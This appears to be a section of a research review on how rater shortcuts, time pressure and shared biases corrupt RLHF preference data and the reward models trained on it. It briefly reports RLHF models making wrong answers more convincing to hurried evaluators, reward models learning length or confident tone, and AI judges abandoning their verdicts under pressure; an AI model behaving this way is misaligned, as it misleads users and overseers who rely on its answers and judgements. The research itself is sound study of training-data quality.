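Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, selecting those for which the model's confidence was highest. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the top tenth of pairs by confidence. They suggest that experts then review the selected pairs. Without that review, the method could repeat earlier raters' mistakes. If those raters favoured long answers, the model's confidence would be highest for pairs in which the longer answer won, and new raters would have to favour length to pass the check.

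Different shortcuts get past different checks. The table shows what would probably happen to five kinds of rater.

| What the rater does | Check tasks with a clear answer | Repeated items | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Gets about half wrong | Matches about half | Fast, unless they wait before submitting |
| Picks the worse answer on purpose | Gets nearly all wrong | Matches nearly all | Slower, because they have to read |
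| Always picks the longer answer | Passes if the key favours length | Matches all | Fast |
| Copies a chatbot's choice | Probably passes | Matches most | Usually fast |
| Reads carefully but has unusual taste | Passes | Matches most | Slow |

A vendor that judged raters only by the time they took would rank the careful reader last. If it treated very quick work as a sign of AI use, as the reviewers on OpenAI's projects do, it would catch some cheats but teach the others to wait until their speed looked normal before submitting. Many of the MTurk workers whom Huang and colleagues surveyed already did something like this when a task had a minimum time.

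Checks that reward agreement can push careful raters the same way. Suppose a rater sees a subtle error in one answer but expects the reviewer and most colleagues to miss it. If her score depends on matching them, she does better by choosing the flawed answer. Choosing the other one and explaining why risks a low mark and takes time that the AET may not allow. Experienced raters can learn to predict a hurried reviewer's verdict, and their scores will rise as a result.

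A vendor can make this less likely by having an expert review the answer key when several raters with good records miss the same check task, before anyone loses work. It can also let raters contest a result and pay them for the time they spend explaining why. For preferences, repeating items to test a rater's consistency is fairer than using an answer key, provided the vendor also includes some clear factual errors to catch people who follow a fixed rule. Even this would miss a rater who copies a capable chatbot, because the chatbot would find most of the clear errors and give much the same answer twice.

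## What faulty ratings do to a trained model

A rater who always picks the longer answer or copies a chatbot's choice can pass a vendor's checks, and the developer then trains the model on that rater's labels. The damage to the model depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the mistakes tend to favor the same kind of answer.

### Random errors

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B at a rate *p*, but slips and misclicks reverse a share *e* of the labels. Some of the labels for A then come from people who preferred A, and the rest from people who preferred B and slipped. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add the two groups together:

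$$\text{observed rate} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

If *p* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, the developer sees a rate of 0.68. A is still ahead, but the difference between the two scores under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A rater who guesses at random on 40% of items and judges the rest correctly also has an *e* of 0.2, because half of the guesses are right by luck.

For any value of *p*, A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The developer can make up for this by collecting more judgements, but the number needed for the same certainty grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

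| Share of labels reversed | Observed rate for A, if the true rate is 80% | Judgements needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 6 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |
| 45% | 53% | 100 times |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

When more than half of the ratings are wrong, the reward model learns to favour the worse answer. Hurried raters can be wrong that often, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were when they judged the answers of one model after RLHF.

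The table assumes the same error rate for every item. Xu and colleagues reject that assumption, partly because long answers are harder to judge. Uneven errors can distort what a model learns even if they are random within each item. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, and 70% prefer a polite answer to a rude one. If raters short of time reverse 30% of the labels on accuracy but only 5% of those on politeness, 62% of the labels will favour the accurate answer and 68% the polite one. The reward model would then learn that politeness matters more than accuracy, the opposite of what careful raters think.

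### Errors that lean the same way

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short, correct answer to a long, padded one. Half of the ratings come from people with enough time, who choose the short answer as often as users would. The other half come from hurried raters, only 35% of whom choose it. Overall, the short answer gets 47.5% of the ratings and loses. It would still come out ahead by chance in about 27% of samples of 100 ratings, but almost never in samples of 10,000. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of raters would therefore make the developer more confident that users prefer the long answer, when most prefer the short one.

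*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a general formula for how raters' working conditions change the overall preference rate. If a condition affects a share *f* of the ratings and shifts the preference rate among them by δ, the overall rate shifts by *f*δ. In the example, *f* is 0.5 and δ is −0.25, so the overall rate falls by 12.5 percentage points.

Even a small shift can matter after the final training step. The paper gives the example of a condition that affects 20% of ratings and shifts them by 15 points. This turns an even split into 53% to 47% and adds about 0.12 to the difference between the two answers' scores. With ideal training, the odds of the model giving the favoured answer then rise by the factor

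$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, Δ*r* is the change in the score difference and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds more than triple. But training magnifies real preferences too. A genuine 60% preference would multiply the odds by about 58, so a bias this small mainly decides between answers that careful raters would find about equally good.

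A large workforce offers less protection than its size suggests if the raters share a vendor, a set of rules and a deadline. In the paper's hypothetical example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a weak correlation of 0.1 between judgements in the same group, and together provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

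### Experiments that add wrong labels

To see how rating errors affect a trained model, researchers can corrupt a known share of the labels and train on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. They needed a correct label for every pair of answers, so they trained a large reward model on existing human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong and trained a small language model on the resulting labels by direct preference optimisation. They measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's.

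When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped somewhat with 45% of the labels wrong, but did harm at 50%. This faster decline at higher error rates fits the table above. Gao and colleagues highlight the 30-point loss in their summary, and Xu and colleagues repeat it, but it applies only when close to half the labels are already wrong.

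Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: labels reversed at random, errors made more likely when two answers were close in quality, and random noise added to the scores behind the labels. All three did about the same harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate of errors matters more than the type. But none was biased towards a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a bias that hurried raters share.

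Newer work also finds that reward models tolerate moderate random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The score was 0.843 after training on clean labels, 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%. About half of all random labels are correct by chance, so 25% and 50% random labels correspond to roughly 12.5% and 25% of labels reversed. The paper also found that systematic shifts in the labels did little damage. That would count against the argument about shared bias only if the shifts changed which answer won. A shift can leave the winners unchanged, as when a rater calls every better answer "much better".

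Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed up to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons, and trained two reward models on the results. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers halved in the smaller model when 16% of the labels were reversed, and in the larger one at 33%. Accuracy hardly changed at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed.

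Wu warns that developers who watch only accuracy will miss the corruption. The flip formula suggests a milder reading, that accuracy may hold steady because the model still ranks the answers in the same order. If careful raters would agree on a pair 95% of the time, reversing 16% of the labels roughly halves the difference between the two answers' scores but doesn't change which one scores higher.

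Wu's result on length is more worrying, because it suggests that random mistakes by raters could produce a systematic bias in the reward model even if no rater has that bias. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of the labels reversed, although Wu seems to use a different measure of correlation for the second figure. Labels that are half reversed contain no information about quality, so the model apparently relied on length instead.

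Wu also reversed all the labels in a chosen 30% of the data. The reward signal nearly disappeared when these were the pairs with the closest scores, and stayed largely intact when they were the pairs with the largest score differences. Gao and colleagues had found no extra harm from errors on close pairs, but their method never made the wrong label more likely than the right one. Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, which is more like a bias that raters share than a series of separate mistakes.

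In a last test, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels. A reward model trained with half of its labels reversed chose no better than chance. Yet the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Wu did not retrain a language model, so the test does not show what a model trained with a bad reward model would be like.

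In the experiments by Wu and by Gao and colleagues, the models trained on corrupted labels were small, with 2 billion parameters or fewer. Both studies also used the scores of a reward model trained on human labels as the truth, so any bias that the original raters shared counted as correct and could not be detected.

### Wrong labels already in the data

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for errors already present in the HH-RLHF preference dataset. They trained ten reward models on it, shuffling the data each time, and averaged the models' score differences between the two answers in each pair. In about 25% of pairs, the answer the rater had rejected scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on the rater's choice.

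The researchers checked their method by having GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly favoured the rater's choice, and on only 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly favoured the other answer. Where the reward models scored the two answers almost equally, it agreed 54.4% of the time. In one such near-tie from the training data, a user wanted an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asked what kind of programme they were looking for, so more time would not help a rater choose between them.

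Reward models trained only on the most disputed tenth of the data, or only on the next tenth, did worse than guessing. Reversing the labels in these groups improved the results. Wang and colleagues then used corrected data to train language models. GPT-4 judged these models' replies to harmful requests clearly better than those of a model trained in the usual way, but the gain on ordinary requests was smaller. One of the successful methods changed no labels and adjusted only how much training emphasised clear preferences, so corrected labels can't explain the whole improvement.

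Whether the corrections were right depends on whose judgement is treated as correct. On the original human labels, the reward model trained without the corrections scored higher than those trained with them. Wang and colleagues say it had learned the errors in the data. This is plausible, but GPT-4 both supplied the alternative labels and judged the final answers. If GPT-4 and the ten reward models all tend to rate thorough-looking answers higher, a careful rater who preferred a short answer would look mistaken.

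Other estimates for the same dataset are higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels (125,334 of 321,600) are wrong. In another part of Wu's study, 50 people on Prolific agreed with only 56.1% of the original labels they saw. None of these figures separates mistakes from differences in taste.

The harm done by a shorter time limit depends on which estimate of the error rate is right. Going by Gao and colleagues' results, a limit that added three percentage points of random errors would do little harm if 25% of the labels were already wrong. If 39% were already wrong, it would raise the error rate into the range where performance falls steeply.

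### Confident answers and missed mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides good evidence that raters share a bias. The researchers collected 1,500 answers from five models, using hidden instructions to make some answers sound cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers on Prolific marked each answer for various kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

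| Style the researchers asked for | Answers in which workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but workers marked the fewest in them. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they missed about four in ten of the errors in cautious answers and nine in ten of those in authoritative ones. The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 answers per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the styles is large enough to take seriously.

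The workers were not obviously careless. In a related experiment with 900 answers, the researchers included some replies to the wrong question, and workers rated these below the genuine replies more than 97% of the time. The workers also agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure that corrects for chance. A vendor that screened workers with simple check tasks and agreement rates would have had no reason to suspend them.

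Hosking and colleagues describe no time limit, but they paid 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left very little time to look up facts. The researchers didn't vary the time or the pay, so we can't tell how many more errors a longer check would have caught.

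Separate groups of workers scored the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness. The two scores correlated at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such judgements could easily learn to reward a confident tone. In the related experiment, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were equally good. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is a better test of whether RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

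In one study, workers who had to check for specific errors before giving a quality score took those errors into account more than workers who gave only the score. A client might get better scores simply by putting the factual questions first, if the time allotted for the task is long enough to answer them.

### Strain on the rater

Researchers can measure how long an answer is and how confidently it is worded, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a bias that would be harder to see. Raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. If many raters work under the same strain, the reward model could learn their preference. The resulting chatbot would readily validate a distressed user but be slow to suggest practical help.

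Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and do not claim direct evidence that strain changed preference raters' judgements or entered any particular model's training data. They draw partly on psychological work suggesting that people use their mood as a cue when they evaluate things.

One proposed audit, which outsiders could carry out, uses 200 prompts in four equal groups: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases such as mentions of suicidal thoughts. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model and measures, among other things, how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much of it redirects the user towards help. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style should be strong on distressing prompts and close to normal on neutral ones. An increase in warmth across all prompts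 would be evidence against it.

The audit could detect this pattern but not its cause, because a developer may also have chosen a comforting style on purpose. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented model. It has the same limit, because GPT-4o rather than human raters judged the model's new preference comparisons. The pilot can therefore test the measurements but not how strain affects human raters.

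A more direct test needs vendors' records. The paper predicts that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, which a vendor could check if it kept each rater's task history. Vendors could also use these records to study deadlines. If raters chose the longer answer 55% of the time before a cut in the AET and 62% afterwards, on similar pairs, that would be good evidence that haste increased their preference for longer answers.

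### Filtering and repeated ratings

Developers can try to remove bad labels before training. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs with a high confidence score. At a threshold of 0.8, this improved the trained model when errors clustered on close pairs, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help when errors were spread evenly, and a threshold of 0.99 left too little data. The researchers calculated confidence from the reward model they treated as the truth. Developers have no such model, so filtering would probably work less well in practice. Two standard ways of stopping a model from fitting its data too closely did not help.

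Another approach keeps all the data but gives doubtful labels less influence. Xu and colleagues' method estimates the chance that each label is reversed, using the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart they seem in quality. Training then gives the label the usual influence multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2e)\,p}{(1-2e)\,p + e}$$

where *p* is the model's current estimate that the chosen answer is really better and *e* is the estimated chance of a reversal. If *p* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, the label has about 71% of its usual influence. If *e* is 0.5, it has none, and above that training pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

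Reversing the labels estimated to be wrong can work well if the estimates are right. But a method that learns to identify mistakes from the labels alone has trouble with a mistake that most raters make. If most raters favour long answers, the few who chose the short one will seem to be the ones who made a mistake, and reversing their labels would strengthen the bias.

Repeated ratings also can't correct a bias that all the raters share, though they do reduce random error. If each of three raters makes random errors 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. Even against random error, repeated ratings may not be the best use of money, because by the rule of thumb behind the first table, single ratings of three different pairs give the reward model more information than three ratings of one pair. The main advantage of repeated ratings is that the developer can see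 where raters disagree, and so which guidelines to rewrite.

Asking raters to explain their choices may catch fewer mistakes than expected. In Wu's Prolific study, participants chose the better of two answers and then justified the choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". The original choices may have been sound, but a reviewer can't assume that a fluent explanation records how the rater decided, or even which answer the rater preferred.

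### Experts, AI judges and automatic checks

Developers can also replace crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected group of trained raters who have a reason to take care, although they did not test this. Reading carefully themselves, they found errors in nearly five times as many ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did. Specialists should be better at catching errors that a lay reader can't recognise. But specialists can also be rushed, and Mercor's described time targets that kept shrinking.

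An AI judge is cheap and does not tire, but it isn't clearly more accurate than a human rater. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates for MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, which ranged from 19% to 37% for people and from 15% to 34% for AI judges. If one AI judge labels a whole dataset, any bias it has will affect all the labels, as it would with a single human rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that a bias could pass from a judge to the model trained on its choices, and then to later models, without any human rater involved.

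Wu tested how firmly 15 AI judges held to their choices. After a judge picked an answer, Wu sent a follow-up message calmly thanking it for picking the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim in no more than 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. When Wu instead pressed a judge to abandon its real choice, the typical judge gave in about 91% of the time. These results matter for judges that discuss their verdicts with someone, so a developer who collects one verdict per pair, with no follow-up, avoids both problems.

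A software fault can affect more AI ratings than any single rater could. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of AI ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Researchers found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

Automatic checks avoid raters' errors on tasks with testable results, but they are only as good as the tests, as Wen and colleagues found with computer programs. Earlier ratings can also still influence training. The last training stage of Tulu 3 uses automatic checks and no new preference labels, but the component that predicts future rewards starts as a copy of a reward model trained on preferences.

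It is hard to establish how much current training still depends on human ratings. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes developers combining millions of human-labelled comparisons from public and private sources to train leading models, but doesn't give their share of the total. Tulu 3 shows that a developer can collect new preferences from an AI judge instead. Mercor's large daily payments to contractors are evidence of strong demand for human judgement, but they also cover difficult problems, corrected answers and marking schemes, so they don't show how many preference comparisons developers still use.
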